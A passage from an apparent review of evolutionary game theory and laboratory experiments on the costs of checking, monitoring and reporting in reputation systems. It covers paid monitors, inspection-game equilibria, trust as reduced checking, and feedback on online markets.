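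They suggest publishing each agent's past reviews so that donors can judge it from its history. This makes bluffing harder to repeat, and it needs no second-order observer, because a published review is itself evidence that the agent reported. But failures to report leave no record, so an agent with 30 published reviews may have reported on all of its 30 transactions or on 30 out of 3,000. A donor can tell the difference only if it also knows how many transactions there were. Past reviews also don't show whether the reviewer told the truth. If donors reward agents just for posting reviews, the easiest strategy is to post them without looking at the work.

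Gazzale's model of buyers and sellers, which Nakamura and Dieckmann describe, works in much the same way. Sellers see which buyers have reported in the past and make more effort for them because they fear a bad report. Buyers who report therefore get better service, even from sellers they have never met. Gazzale and Khopkar later tested this idea in the laboratory.

### Paying someone else to watch

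Nakamura and Dieckmann start from the observation that information is expensive to collect but cheap to copy. A few specialists can therefore collect it for everyone, as credit agencies do, and recover their costs by charging users. Only agents that pay the fee can see the record, so the earlier model's evading discriminators, which read it for free, can't exist.

The model has two such services, called monitors. Each watches a share *q* of all interactions and charges its clients a fee. A monitor's costs rise with *q* and would be infinite if it watched everything. The clients are discriminators, and the rest of the population, unconditional helpers and defectors, buys nothing.

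A monitor can also cheat by making up reputations for interactions it didn't watch. It labels each donor good with a probability equal to the share of good agents in the population. If 90% of agents are good, the donor has a 90% chance of being labeled good, whatever it did. Faking costs nothing, and a client can't detect it from the labels because the overall proportions look right.

Faking affects the clients' earnings. If all of the labels in that population were fake, a client would refuse a good recipient in about 9% of its encounters. Each mistake saves the client *c* but puts its reputation at risk. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, the values in several of Nakamura and Dieckmann's runs, the client could lose about 0.8 per round if other agents judged it accurately. A client can therefore notice poor quality without checking any labels, by comparing its earnings with those of the other monitor's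 clients.

Monitors compete through their clients' comparisons. From time to time, one monitor slightly changes how much it watches or what it charges. Clients then indicate which monitor they would prefer if the difference continued, and the less popular monitor copies the more popular one. Nakamura and Dieckmann call this "voting by hands", as opposed to "voting by feet", in which clients would leave.

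### Why clients must change monitors before they change strategies

Clients that get poor information can favour the other monitor, which punishes the one that skimped on monitoring. They can instead stop being discriminators and help everyone or nobody. That shrinks the market for both monitors, including the one that did its job, and leaves neither with much reason to watch.

The model has one parameter for how strongly differences in earnings affect clients' votes for monitors, and another for how strongly they affect which strategies agents copy. In the runs that start without any monitoring, if one monitor's clients earn 0.1 more, about 73% of all clients vote for it. But an agent that compares its strategy with one earning 0.1 more copies the better one with a probability barely above 50%, and it would be 50% if the two earned the same. Voting is also much faster than changes of strategy.

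Under these conditions, monitoring can grow from zero. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, a population of half discriminators and half defectors reaches stable monitoring and cooperation under both simple standing and stern judging, but a population with 30% discriminators doesn't under either. Under image scoring, even a population made up entirely of discriminators fails to sustain monitoring. Monitoring increases at first, but discriminators lose their good reputations when they act on the information, and monitoring then disappears.

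Nakamura and Dieckmann compare the clients' slowness to the Red King effect in biology, where the slower-evolving partner in a mutually beneficial relationship can benefit more. By sticking to their strategy, the clients force the monitors to adapt to them. It is unclear how often real users are this patient. A company that gets bad advice from a rating service may well cancel its subscription without replacing it.

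### Strict and mild monitors

Monitors that use stern judging as their assessment rule can establish cooperation with less intense competition, higher monitoring costs and a lower benefit from helping than monitors that use simple standing. But they must watch nearly everything, and the population reaches only intermediate levels of cooperation. If cooperation does become established under simple standing, monitors watch less and the population cooperates more.

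The difference arises because the two monitors keep separate records. Under stern judging, their disagreements multiply as they do under private assessment, and only very thorough monitoring limits them. Simple standing is more forgiving, because both monitors approve of a client that helps someone they disagree about.

Some of this results from having two monitors. Nakamura and Dieckmann's monitors reverse one judgment in ten. In the tax model, a single institution with the same error rate would sustain 90% cooperation under stern judging, because everyone would share its mistakes. Competition gives monitors a reason to do their work, but it also produces two records, and stern judging depends on a shared one. A single institution keeps one record but has to rely on audits to stay honest.

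Competition also doesn't select the rule that produces the most cooperation. If a stern monitor competes with one that uses simple standing, the stern monitor always wins. Its clients refuse the other monitor's clients more often than they are refused in return, so they earn more. An image-scoring monitor can displace a stern one if there are enough defectors, and cooperation then breaks down. Simple standing beats image scoring, so the three rules form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

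The model leaves out several things that could weaken competition. It has only two monitors, and they fake reputations at random, whereas a real monitor might sell good reputations to the highest bidder. Nakamura and Dieckmann also suspect that if clients could leave, one monitor might end up with all of them even if both offered the same service. Its clients would then have nobody to compare their earnings with, so the monitor could safely fake reputations.

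### What others must be able to see

All three remedies make contributions matter to how an agent fares, but they rely on different things being visible.

| Remedy | What must be visible | Who acts on it | What they gain by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-assessment | Who has paid | Discriminators, by refusing non-payers | They save the cost of helping, but only if there are non-payers to refuse |
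| Anticipated reporting | Who is going to report | Donors, by refusing silent recipients | They save the cost of helping and lose no reputation |
| Paid monitors | Whose clients earn more | Clients, by favouring the better monitor | They get better information |

Payment is the easiest of these to establish because it is a past event that one account can record. But it shows only that an agent paid, not that the institution spent the money on accurate judgments. Willingness to report is harder to establish because it requires predicting what an agent will do once it has nothing left to gain from the donor. A monitor's quality is even harder to observe because it appears only in average earnings. A client needs many transactions, and someone to compare itself with, before it can tell bad information from bad luck.

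These remedies avoid the regress that undermined Suzuki and Kimura's second-order observers because, as the last column shows, nobody has to make a sacrifice to reward contributors. Pre-assessment is weakest in this respect. While everyone pays, refusing to help non-payers brings no advantage, so payers that would help non-payers can enter the population.

Nakamura and Dieckmann's is the only one of the three models in which agents pay to read the record. Under simple standing, its clients can keep a good reputation by helping everyone, without buying any information, and no monitor can compete with that option.

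## Models in which an agent saves by not checking

An agent that skips the check saves effort, but it also helps defectors that a check would have exposed, so whether it benefits depends on how common defectors are. A small extension of the standard model that Sasaki and colleagues use illustrates what changes when reading the record takes effort.

### Checkers, non-checkers and defectors

Take the donation game with a shared record and three kinds of agent. Non-checkers, a share *x* of the population, help everyone. Defectors, a share *y*, help nobody. Checkers, a share *z*, pay *k* to look up each recipient, then help the good ones and refuse the bad ones. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, that defectors always have a bad reputation and everyone else a good one, and that refusing a defector counts as good. The payoffs per round are then:

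| | Help received | Help given | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-checker | *b*(*x* + *z*) | −*c* | 0 |
| Checker | *b*(*x* + *z*) | −*c*(*x* + *z*) | −*k* |
| Defector | *bx* | 0 | 0 |

Checkers and non-checkers receive the same help. A checker saves *c* whenever it meets a defector but loses *k* in every encounter, so its net gain over a non-checker is *cy* − *k*, where *y* is the share of defectors in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if *y* is greater than *k*/*c*. A defector saves *c* compared with a non-checker but loses the checkers' help, which is worth *bz*, where *z* is the share of checkers. It does better than a non-checker only if *z* is less than *c*/*b*.

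With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, all three kinds of agent earn 3.5 when 10% are defectors, 20% are checkers and 70% are non-checkers. If everyone helped without checking, each would earn 4, and if everyone checked, 3.9. Agents therefore earn 0.4 less at this balance than they would if everyone checked, although checking reduces an agent's payoff by only 0.1.

When checking takes less effort, there are fewer defectors at equilibrium but just as many checkers. If *k* falls to 0.01, defectors make up 1% and checkers still make up 20%, because it takes that many checkers to make defection unprofitable.

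Unlike the advantage of not reporting, the advantage of not checking disappears once enough defectors are about, and checkers begin to spread again.

### Why the balance doesn't last

Equal payoffs don't guarantee stability. Under replicator dynamics, the population moves away from this balance and ends in defection.

If there are slightly too few checkers, defectors multiply until checking becomes worthwhile, and then checkers multiply until defection no longer is. Once defectors are rare, checking isn't worthwhile and checkers decline again. Whether these swings shrink or grow depends on how extra defectors and extra checkers affect their own growth. Extra defectors slow their own growth slightly, by *cyz*, because they make checking more profitable and so raise the average payoff that defectors have to beat. Extra checkers speed up their own growth by *byz*, because they reduce what defectors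 earn and so lower the average. The net effect is (*b* − *c*)*yz*, which is positive whenever helping is worthwhile at all, so the swings grow. In the example it is 0.08, and each full swing near the balance is about 2.6 times as large as the one before.

In one run of the equations, the population starts with 10% defectors and only 15% checkers. Defectors rise to about 30% before checkers become common enough to push them down to roughly 0.1%. Checkers then earn 0.1 less per round than non-checkers and fall to about 6%, which lets defectors rise to more than 80%. Checkers recover even from this, because they help one another and refuse nearly everyone else. But after they have driven out the defectors, non-checkers spread for so long that hardly any checkers are left when defectors rise a third time, and the defectors take over permanently.

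Nearly every starting mix of the three kinds ends this way in an infinite population. A small population is more likely to recover. In a population of defectors, checkers earn more than the others once their share exceeds *k*/(*b* − *c*), which is 2.5% here. In a population of 50, three checkers are enough, and that many agents could easily switch to checking by chance.

Under stern judging, a non-checker that helps a defector loses its good reputation, so checking is more valuable. The same calculation then gives a balance at about 1% defectors and 22% checkers. This balance is also unstable, but agents have a reason to check even when defectors are rare.

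### Cheating in a market

A buyer that pays a cheat may lose much more than the *c* that a donor wastes on a defector. If the loss is *L*, checking is worthwhile when the fraction of sellers who cheat exceeds *k*/*L*. In the earlier contract translator example, a check cost 2 and a bad translator cost the buyer 40, so the threshold is 5%.

When the cheating rate is below 5%, buyers save money by not checking, which makes cheating safer. Above 5%, buyers do better to check, so cheating becomes riskier. The rate therefore settles near 5% or fluctuates around it. It can't settle at zero, because if no seller cheated, buyers would have no reason to pay for checks. Reducing the cost of a check to 0.2 would lower the rate to 0.5%.

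Sellers' incentives determine how many buyers check. Suppose an honest seller earns 6 from every buyer, while a cheat earns 10 from each buyer that doesn't check and nothing from those that do. Cheating is more profitable as long as fewer than 40% of buyers check. If the marketplace also fines a cheat 5 whenever a check exposes it, that threshold falls to 27%, so fewer buyers check. But the share of sellers that cheat stays at 5%, because the fine changes neither *k* nor *L*.

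Game theorists call this the paradox of the inspection game, in which inspectors decide whether to inspect and citizens decide whether to break the law. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that the crime rate at the classical equilibrium does not depend on the penalty or on what criminals gain. The equivalent of *k*/*L* in this game is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal.

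### When buyers and sellers are separate

In the donation game, checkers and defectors belong to the same population, and an agent can switch between the two. In most markets, buyers copy more successful buyers and sellers copy more successful sellers. A fall in cheating sellers' earnings therefore no longer lowers the average that buyers who check have to beat, which removes the effect that made the swings grow.

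Under the usual replicator equations for two populations, the shares of checking buyers and cheating sellers then circle around the balance without approaching it or moving away. Over a complete cycle, cheating averages exactly *k*/*L*, because the share of checking buyers ends where it began, so the gains from checking in some periods must cancel the losses in others. Cheating can still stay far above or below this average for long stretches.

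*Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance* (2018) describes similar oscillations in a model of firms that may pollute and auditors that may shirk. When the firms and auditors interact on a spatial network instead of mixing freely, the oscillations can die out, leaving little pollution. But if inspections cost too much, auditing becomes ineffective and drives the few compliant firms out of the country.

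In the 2025 inspection model, behaviours cycle when populations are very large, but in finite populations random fluctuations eventually eliminate one of them. High penalties make crime more likely to be the one that disappears, so here they do deter it. Light penalties can also suppress crime, and the risk of crime is greatest at intermediate penalties. If inspectors are extremely rare, penalties again stop mattering, and the outcome depends on how the initial crime rate compares with the ratio of inspection cost to reward.

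The cycles arise partly because agents copy successful strategies slowly and overshoot. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) replaces the population of inspectors with a single inspector who sees the current crime rate and immediately chooses the best response to it. Crime and enforcement then have a stable balance. A marketplace that published an up-to-date cheating rate might help its buyers in a similar way, provided the rate was accurate and they responded quickly, though the balance would still include some cheating.

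### Few checkers can be enough

*Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011) models a market with separate buyers and sellers. Unlike the inspection game, it includes reputations that build up over time, but only for sellers. A buyer decides whether to buy, and the seller then decides whether to deliver. An honest sale gives both sides *r*, a number between 0 and 1. If the seller doesn't deliver, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1.

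Because of this asymmetry, even image scoring works. A buyer that refuses a bad seller has no reputation to lose, so the chain of refusals that undermines image scoring in the donation game never starts.

In the cooperative equilibrium, some buyers check sellers' reputations and others buy from anyone. Masuda and Nakamura's formulas give 98% honest sellers and 23% of buyers checking when *r* = 0.8, each rating has a 2% chance of being wrong, each buyer has a 10% chance of doing the opposite of what it intends, and all buyers rate honestly. This mix is stable, unlike the one in the donation game example, but there is also a second stable equilibrium in which every seller cheats and nobody intends to buy.

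In this model, 77% of buyers don't check reputations, even though checking is free. Cheats are rare enough that many bad reputations are mistakes. At the equilibrium, more than half of the sellers with a bad reputation that buyers meet are honest. Buying from a seller with a bad reputation breaks even on average, so a buyer gains nothing by avoiding one.

If the formulas include a charge of 0.05 per check, the two kinds of buyer earn the same only when about 8% of sellers cheat, up from 2%. This increase of about six percentage points is close to *k*/*L*, which is 5% here. The share of buyers that check stays at 23% because it depends on what keeps sellers honest. The calculation gives the new balance but doesn't test whether it is stable.

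The market can also work with few honest raters if the gains from honest trade are large. With the same error rates, at least 3.8% of buyers must base their ratings on sellers' actual behavior if *r* is 0.8, and at least 60% if *r* is 0.2. Masuda and Nakamura hold this share fixed and acknowledge that buyers might stop rating if it cost them something.

### Using a free substitute for the record

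An agent that skips checking individual track records can still be selective about whom it trusts. For instance, a purchasing agent might judge an unfamiliar seller by the company that runs it. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata et al., 2024) models such a shortcut. Agents belong to groups, and a donor can either pay an access cost to see the recipient's own reputation or use the reputation of the recipient's group for free. An observer forms a group's reputation by judging one randomly chosen member.

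This shortcut needn't do any harm if the population contains only discriminators. When they all rely on group reputations, they can cooperate at a high rate, sometimes higher than if they used individual ones, because group reputations may be more widely shared and so cause fewer disagreements.

Defectors can exploit group reputations. A donor's own conduct hardly affects the reputation of a large group, so a defector gets about as much help as anyone else in its group. Kawakatsu and colleagues let three strategies compete under stern judging with public reputations, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Some agents always pay for the individual reputation, some always use the group's, and some always defect. When access costs 0.1, the agents that pay can persist from a wide range of starting mixes. When it costs enough, agents that use group reputations displace them, and defectors then displace those agents.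 Kawakatsu and colleagues compare the shortcut to a Trojan horse, because defectors couldn't have invaded the original population directly.

This sequence resembles the one in the donation game example, where non-checkers replace checkers and defectors can then spread. But non-checkers help everyone and know that they aren't using the record, whereas agents that use group reputations still refuse some recipients. Someone watching the market would see agents consulting reputations and acting on them, even though individual agents had little reason left to behave well.

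Agents can also keep skipping checks after the access cost that led them to skip has fallen. In one version of the model, agents that use group reputations about 85% of the time continue to do so as the access cost falls, and switch abruptly to individual reputations only when it drops below about 0.35. A small reduction in the access cost may therefore have no effect, even if agents that were already checking would have continued at the reduced cost.

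### Checking less once a partner has earned trust

An agent that deals with the same partner repeatedly can save by checking less often. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) defines trust as reduced monitoring. Monitoring here means finding out whether the partner cooperated in the previous round, for example by testing the work it delivered, rather than by consulting a public record.

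The trusting strategy begins as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. During this phase the agent checks every round, and each check lowers its payoff. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, the agent cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks with probability *p*. If it discovers a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

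Han and colleagues mostly use 50 rounds, *p* = 0.25, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and a cost of 0.25 per check. With a partner that always cooperates, the agent checks 3 times before it trusts, then an average of 0.25 × 47 = 11.75 times over the remaining 47 rounds.

| | Tit-for-tat | Trusting strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in 50 rounds | 50 | 14.75 |
| Total cost of checks | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| Average payoff per round | 0.75 | 0.93 |

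The risk is a partner that cooperates until the agent trusts it and then defects. The number of rounds in which it can exploit the agent averages

(1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁷)/*p*

which is almost exactly 4 when *p* is 0.25. The agent loses 4 in those rounds, and its partner gains 8. With *p* at 0.04, the exploitation would last about 21 rounds.

Most of the agent's losses in this encounter come after it discovers the betrayal, when it loses another 10.75 by continuing to check a partner that never cooperates again. A buyer that could find another supplier would avoid this loss, so the model probably overstates the damage a traitor does in an open market.

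At these settings, a traitor does worse than the trusting agents around it, averaging about 0.2 per round to their 0.93. By the payoff formulas, a lone traitor would do better than the trusting agents only if they checked in fewer than about 3.5% of rounds.

### When trust raises cooperation

Han and colleagues let five strategies compete in a population of 100: the trusting strategy, the traitor, tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. The trusting strategy is the most common when a check costs up to about 30% as much as cooperating. At higher costs, defectors are the most common. But adding trusting agents and traitors to the other three strategies raises cooperation even when a check costs nearly as much as cooperating. At that cost, tit-for-tat does badly because it checks every round.

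Trust reduces cooperation when checking takes little effort and trusting agents hardly ever do it. Tit-for-tat would work well in that case, and careless trust mainly helps traitors. Short relationships with very high stakes also favour traitors, because one successful betrayal can be worth more than all the cooperation that would have followed, but longer relationships reverse this advantage.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games and allows agents to make mistakes. Without mistakes, trust increases cooperation mainly when defecting is very tempting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It adds little in the Stag Hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. Once cooperation is established there, unconditional cooperators do well without checking anyone.

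Trust is more useful when agents make mistakes. A single accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players, but a trusting agent often doesn't notice it and keeps cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust adds most to cooperation when agents make mistakes in 2–3% of rounds. With mistakes, trust also helps in the Stag Hunt. The best level of checking differs between the games. Reducing *p* from 0.25 to 0.04 increases cooperation in the Stag Hunt but reduces it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

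Both models hold *p* fixed, so they omit a problem similar to that of the non-checkers. While all partners cooperate, an agent that checks in 5% of rounds after the threshold saves about 2.35 over 50 rounds compared with one that checks in 25%. If agents copied whichever level of checking earned most, *p* would probably fall until agents could gain by betraying their partners. Perret and colleagues suggest letting *p* and the trust threshold evolve in future work.

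The results also concern repeated partners. An agent that meets each seller once never gets past the initial three rounds. Perret and colleagues think the approach could apply to indirect reciprocity when third-party information is costly, but they don't model this case. For example, a buyer might check a seller's record carefully a few times and then only occasionally. The buyer would still need a history with that seller, or a report from someone who has one.

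### How much observation a shared record needs

If checking takes a lot of resources, it helps to know how much information a reputation system can do without. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase compare two kinds of missing information that look alike but have different effects.

Under incomplete observation, observers see a donor's action only with a certain probability, and otherwise the donor keeps its old reputation. This doesn't change the conditions under which cooperation is stable. If observers see one action in five, a refusal has only a 20% chance of damaging the donor's reputation, but the damage lasts five times as long on average. With *b* = 5, a donor with a bad reputation then loses 25 instead of 5, so the expected loss from refusing is still 20% of 25, or 5.

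This works only if agents stay in the system long enough. In the earlier example with seven rounds, defectors could prosper when observers reported very few acts, because many defectors died before anyone reported them. The result also depends on a shared record. If agents keep private opinions, they disagree more when they observe less, and cooperation can become unstable.

Under reputation fading, the recipient's reputation is available only with probability *q_f* when a donor has to decide. For everyone to cooperate, donors must help recipients whose reputation they don't know. This gives the same condition as Nowak and Sigmund's, that *q_f* must exceed *c*/*b*, or 20% with the usual numbers.

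Skipping a check is more like fading than incomplete observation, because a donor that doesn't check has no reputation to act on, while a missing report leaves an old reputation that a later donor can still use. The 20% threshold for *q_f* is the same as the 20% of checkers needed to deter defectors in the donation game example, since in both cases a defector loses help only when the donor knows its reputation. In Kim and Murase's model, however, the availability of reputations is fixed, and no donor can save money by ignoring them.

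Their model also allows donors to punish bad recipients instead of just refusing to help them. If punishing lowers the donor's payoff by 0.5 and the recipient's by 4, reputations need to be available only about 11% of the time. Fully cooperative agents rarely have to punish anyone, so they lose little by it. Punishment works less well when records contain errors, because donors then punish agents that did nothing wrong.

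An assessment rule called Staying reduces observation in another way. When the recipient has a good reputation, the rule works like image scoring. When the recipient has a bad reputation, the donor's reputation doesn't change whatever the donor does, so nobody has to watch the encounter or decide whether a refusal was fair.

Staying has a particular advantage when defectors are common. Under simple standing and stern judging, a defector that refuses to help a bad recipient gets a good reputation and can then exploit discriminators, whereas under Staying its reputation remains bad. With *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1, free access to reputations and error rates of 1%, discriminators need to make up about 2% of the population to take over from defectors under Staying, compared with about 66% under image scoring, simple standing or stern judging.

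In the donation game example, defectors were always labeled bad and everyone else was always labeled good, as happens under Staying when nobody makes mistakes. With a checking cost of 0.1, checkers therefore need to make up only 2.5% of the population to spread among defectors under Staying, compared with about 24% under simple standing or stern judging.

The Staying rule does less to keep agents checking reputations once a population is cooperative. Observers don't have to assess how donors treat bad recipients, but a cooperative population has few bad recipients, so this saves them little. Donors still have to look up every recipient to find the bad ones, and a donor that helps a bad recipient without looking keeps its good reputation.

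## Experiments on whether people pay to check and to report

In the models, strategies spread according to what they earn, so agents eventually stop paying for anything that brings them no return. Experimenters can instead offer real people the choice. They pay participants in cash, set a price for looking up or reporting a partner, and count how many people pay it.

### Paying for a partner's history

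In *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011) had students play a trust game. An investor started with 35 points and could keep them or hand them to a trustee. If handed over, they became 100 points, and the trustee either returned 45 and kept 55 or kept everything. Each group had three investors and three trustees, and a computer paired them anonymously and at random in every period. Each sequence of periods had a 20% chance of ending after every period, so it lasted five periods on average.

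Thirty-six people in six groups played under three conditions. In the first, investors saw no history. In the second, they saw for free how often their trustee had returned money earlier in the sequence. In the third, they could pay 2 points to see that information. Trustees never learned whether their investor had paid. The table shows the share of encounters in which the investor invested and the trustee returned money.

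| Order of the phases | No history | Free history | History for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history, free, paid (three groups) | 43% | 79% | 80% |
| Free, no history, paid (three groups) | 26% | 77% | 50% |

Investors bought a history only about 24% of the time. Of the 36 participants, 17 never bought one and nine bought one more than half the time. Even so, investors trusted more and trustees returned money more often than when no history was available. Participants also earned more, about 41 points per period compared with 35, after subtracting what they paid for histories.

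The paid phase always came last, which weakens this result. Three groups went straight from free histories to paid ones, so their high trust may have been partly habit. The other three groups are more informative, because they had just played without histories and their trust rose from 26% to 50% in the paid phase. But they too had seen free histories earlier in the session, and three groups is a very small sample.

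### How a few buyers could be enough

A history covers only the current sequence, so nobody has one in the first period. A trustee who always returns money can earn 55 per period, or 275 over an average sequence. One who always keeps it earns 100 in the first period, and after that gets money only from investors who don't look. If a share *s* of investors buy histories and the rest always invest, the second trustee's total is

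100 + 400 × (1 − *s*)

The two totals are equal when *s* is about 56%, which is the rate of buying that Duffy and colleagues predicted. They also predicted that about 6% of trustees would cheat. This is the same balance between checkers and cheats as in the inspection game. A history costs 2 and investing with a cheat loses 35, so when about 6% of trustees cheat, checking costs about as much as it saves on average.

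By this formula, a trustee who always kept the money would have earned about 400 at the observed rate of buying, far more than 275. Yet trustees returned about 88% of investments after the first period.

Trustees returned about 63% of investments even when nobody could see a history, so many of them probably needed no deterrent. The others couldn't tell whether their investor had checked, and may have overestimated how many investors did. The groups were also small enough for a trustee to meet the same investor again one time in three, and investors became less willing to invest with anyone after a trustee had cheated them. The formula leaves out this extra loss from cheating.

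In one group, investors bought a history at only 1 of 75 opportunities, and trustees returned 99% of investments. The possibility of a check may have been enough to deter cheating in that group, or the trustees may have needed no deterrent. In the group with the least reliable trustees, who returned 63% of investments, investors bought a history a third of the time. Across the six groups, investors generally bought more histories where trustees cheated more, which suggests that people check more once they have reason to worry.

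Investors probably checked less often than was in their own interest. About 12% of investments brought no return, so a history that reliably identified the cheats would have saved an investor about 4 points on average, twice its price. But a point was worth only half a cent, so the net gain was about a cent per period, which is easy to ignore.

### What people look up and what they ignore

In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), 160 people played 100 rounds of a helping game in groups of ten. A donor could give up 200 points so that a recipient gained 250. Every donor saw the recipient's last three decisions for free. In 12 of the 16 groups, the donor could also pick one of those decisions and see what the recipient had known about their own partner at the time. This second-order information was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

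The published counts imply that donors checked track records in roughly 54% of decisions when checking was free and 11% when it cost 5 points. This fee was less than two euro cents, or 2.5% of the cost of helping, but it reduced checking by about four-fifths.

Charging for requests also changed what people looked up. Refusals accounted for 62.5% of the free requests and 87.5% of the paid ones. Combined with the request counts, these shares imply that donors looked into a refusal in about 34% of decisions when it was free and 10% when it wasn't. For acts of help, the figures were about 20% and 1%. Stern judging, unlike simple standing, requires knowing whether help went to someone bad, and people hardly ever paid to learn that.

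Donors asked for second-order information most often when the free record was mixed, apparently to settle doubtful cases. Those who looked into a refusal were much more likely to help if the recipient had refused someone selfish. Donors helped 48% of the time without access to second-order information, 51% when they had to pay for it and 60% when it was free, but these differences were not statistically significant. Helping declined over the rounds unless the information was free, in which case helping held up until the final rounds.

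People can also look up information and then ignore it. Okada and colleagues had 152 students play more than 50 rounds of a similar game, in which donors could look up the recipient's own actions and the reputations of the people the recipient had dealt with, in either order. According to Research Outreach's *Social dilemmas reveal selective inattention in indirect reciprocity*, donors who learned that these people had bad reputations ignored how the recipient had treated them. If donors learned this first, they often didn't look up the recipient's actions at all. Okada calls this selective inattention and notes that it fits the Staying rule, under which a donor's reputation doesn't change after an encounter with a bad recipient.

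Tateishi and Imada summarise the same experiment differently. They say most donors looked at both kinds of information but gave priority to the recipient's own actions, and helped anyone who had helped others. They also describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which showing donors the second-order information did not change how they treated people who had refused to help. Counting how often people look up information may therefore overstate how much they rely on it.

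Checking on other group members seems to follow a similar pattern. Liu, Sonntag and Zizzo (2020), in *Information defaults in repeated public good provision*, let members of a group see what the others had contributed to a common pool. Almost everyone took the information when it was free, and about a third did when they had to pay for it.

### Paying to warn strangers

A participant who pays to see a partner's history may avoid a loss, but in the experiment in *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015), paying to report could never benefit the reporter. Participants played two rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with different partners and had to choose at the start whether to cooperate in both or defect in both. After the first round, each could report their partner's choice to that partner's next opponent, who could then change their own choice in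 response. A report cost $1, $0.50, $0.05 or nothing, depending on the session. The computer passed on the true choice, so reporters could not lie.

Most cooperators whose partner had defected paid to report it, even though purely selfish participants would never pay for a report here and Suzuki and Kimura's model predicts that paid reporting eventually disappears. Reports on cooperators and reports by defectors were far less common. People also reported less often when reporting cost money than when it was free.

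These reports can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish people. Kamei and Putterman calculate that a selfish player who expects every defector and no cooperator to be reported should cooperate if more than 20% of the others do. As with the trustees, this decision depends on how much reporting people expect.

A report on a defector both warns the next person and punishes the defector, so the experiment can't fully separate kindness from revenge. *Sharing Information* (Rockenbach and Sadrieh, 2009) removed revenge as a motive by having people report on cards. Participants took turns drawing 20 cards from a box of 60 and decided which to keep, usually without knowing their values. In one version, a quarter of the cards were worth −12 points and the rest +4. In another, a quarter were worth +12 and the rest −4. Participants could then pay 1 point (2 cents) per card to reveal the values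 of cards they had kept to those who came after them.

Of the 153 participants, who each took part only once, about 61% revealed at least one card, but they revealed only 15% of the cards they could have. The usefulness of a record depends more on the share of cards revealed, and here most of the information never reached anyone else.

Players did reveal the most important cards, those worth 12 or −12, much more often than the others. In a full chain of seven, the first player could spend 1 point to reveal a −12 card and save the later players about 15 points in total. Yet first players revealed the smallest share of their cards, about 11%. Rockenbach and Sadrieh suggest that early players were reluctant to fall further behind those who would benefit from their reports. The first users of a new reputation system are in a similar position, because they find an empty record and their reports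 can help the most people.

In a 2018 experiment at the University of York, however, participants played an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners and rarely paid to report what a partner had done. Kamei and Putterman's participants decided only once whether to pay to report, so their results may be weak evidence of how long people would keep paying.

### Rewarding buyers who report

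*Remain silent and ye shall suffer* (Gazzale and Khopkar, 2011) tested the mechanism from Gazzale's *Giving Gossips Their Due* (2009), in which buyers known to report get better service. Buyers in two laboratory markets could pay to leave feedback on sellers. In one of the markets, sellers could also see how often each buyer had left feedback before.

Buyers in the ordinary market already left enough feedback, especially negative feedback, to make honesty worthwhile for sellers. Publishing buyers' feedback histories didn't improve outcomes. Sellers used the histories to identify buyers they could safely cheat, and shipped less often to those not known for leaving feedback. Among experienced participants, sellers became, if anything, slightly less trustworthy.

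The donation game doesn't capture this danger, because a donor that refuses a silent recipient only withholds a favour. In a market, a seller that mistreats a silent buyer takes its money and sends nothing. Silent buyers have a reason to start reporting, but until they do, dishonest sellers can use the mechanism to identify buyers to cheat.

Ratings may influence people even when no future partner sees them. In *Reputation and Social (Dis)approval in Feedback Mechanisms*, Lumeau, Masclet and Pénard (2013) compared public and private ratings in a trust game and found that both improved cooperation. Private ratings can't affect how strangers treat someone, so participants presumably cared about approval itself.

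### Feedback in online markets

About half of eBay buyers left feedback in a study by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, according to Harvard Magazine's *Integrity Has Its Price*. The figure dates from the site's early years, so it is weak evidence about current habits, but it shows that a large market can collect many reports from people who are unlikely to deal with the same seller again.

Only 1% of the eBay feedback was negative, whereas people in the laboratory were especially willing to report bad conduct. Most sellers may have been honest. But buyers who complained also risked retaliation, which Kamei and Putterman's design excludes, because eBay sellers could rate buyers too. Before eBay changed its rules, sellers answered more than a third of negative ratings with a negative rating of their own. Airbnb later tested hiding each review until both sides had written theirs. People then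 wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other side had said, and they retaliated less and gave lower ratings.

A missing complaint is easier to interpret if people could have complained. In a trust experiment, Keser and Späth (2020, *The Value of Bad Ratings*) found that participants who could only give a positive rating or stay silent trusted one another less than did participants who could also give a negative rating.

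Coverage can also be very uneven. Rockenbach and Sadrieh found that fewer than 5% of nearly 2,900 Chopin and Mendelssohn recordings on Amazon's German site had any rating in December 2002. The average scores were above 4 out of 5. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2021), in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, start from evidence that the buyers who leave ratings are not a random sample. An average score therefore reflects the experiences that people chose to report, which may differ from the typical one.

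Sellers on the Chinese marketplace Taobao can offer buyers a reward for leaving feedback, rather than relying on goodwill. Li, Tadelis and Zhou, in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, found that items with such rewards sold nearly 30% more and came from better sellers. They argue that only good sellers gain from paying for truthful reviews, so buyers can treat the offer as a sign of quality. The reward also compensates buyers for the effort of reporting, and sellers can recover the expense through higher sales.

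### Choices at a set price and selection over time

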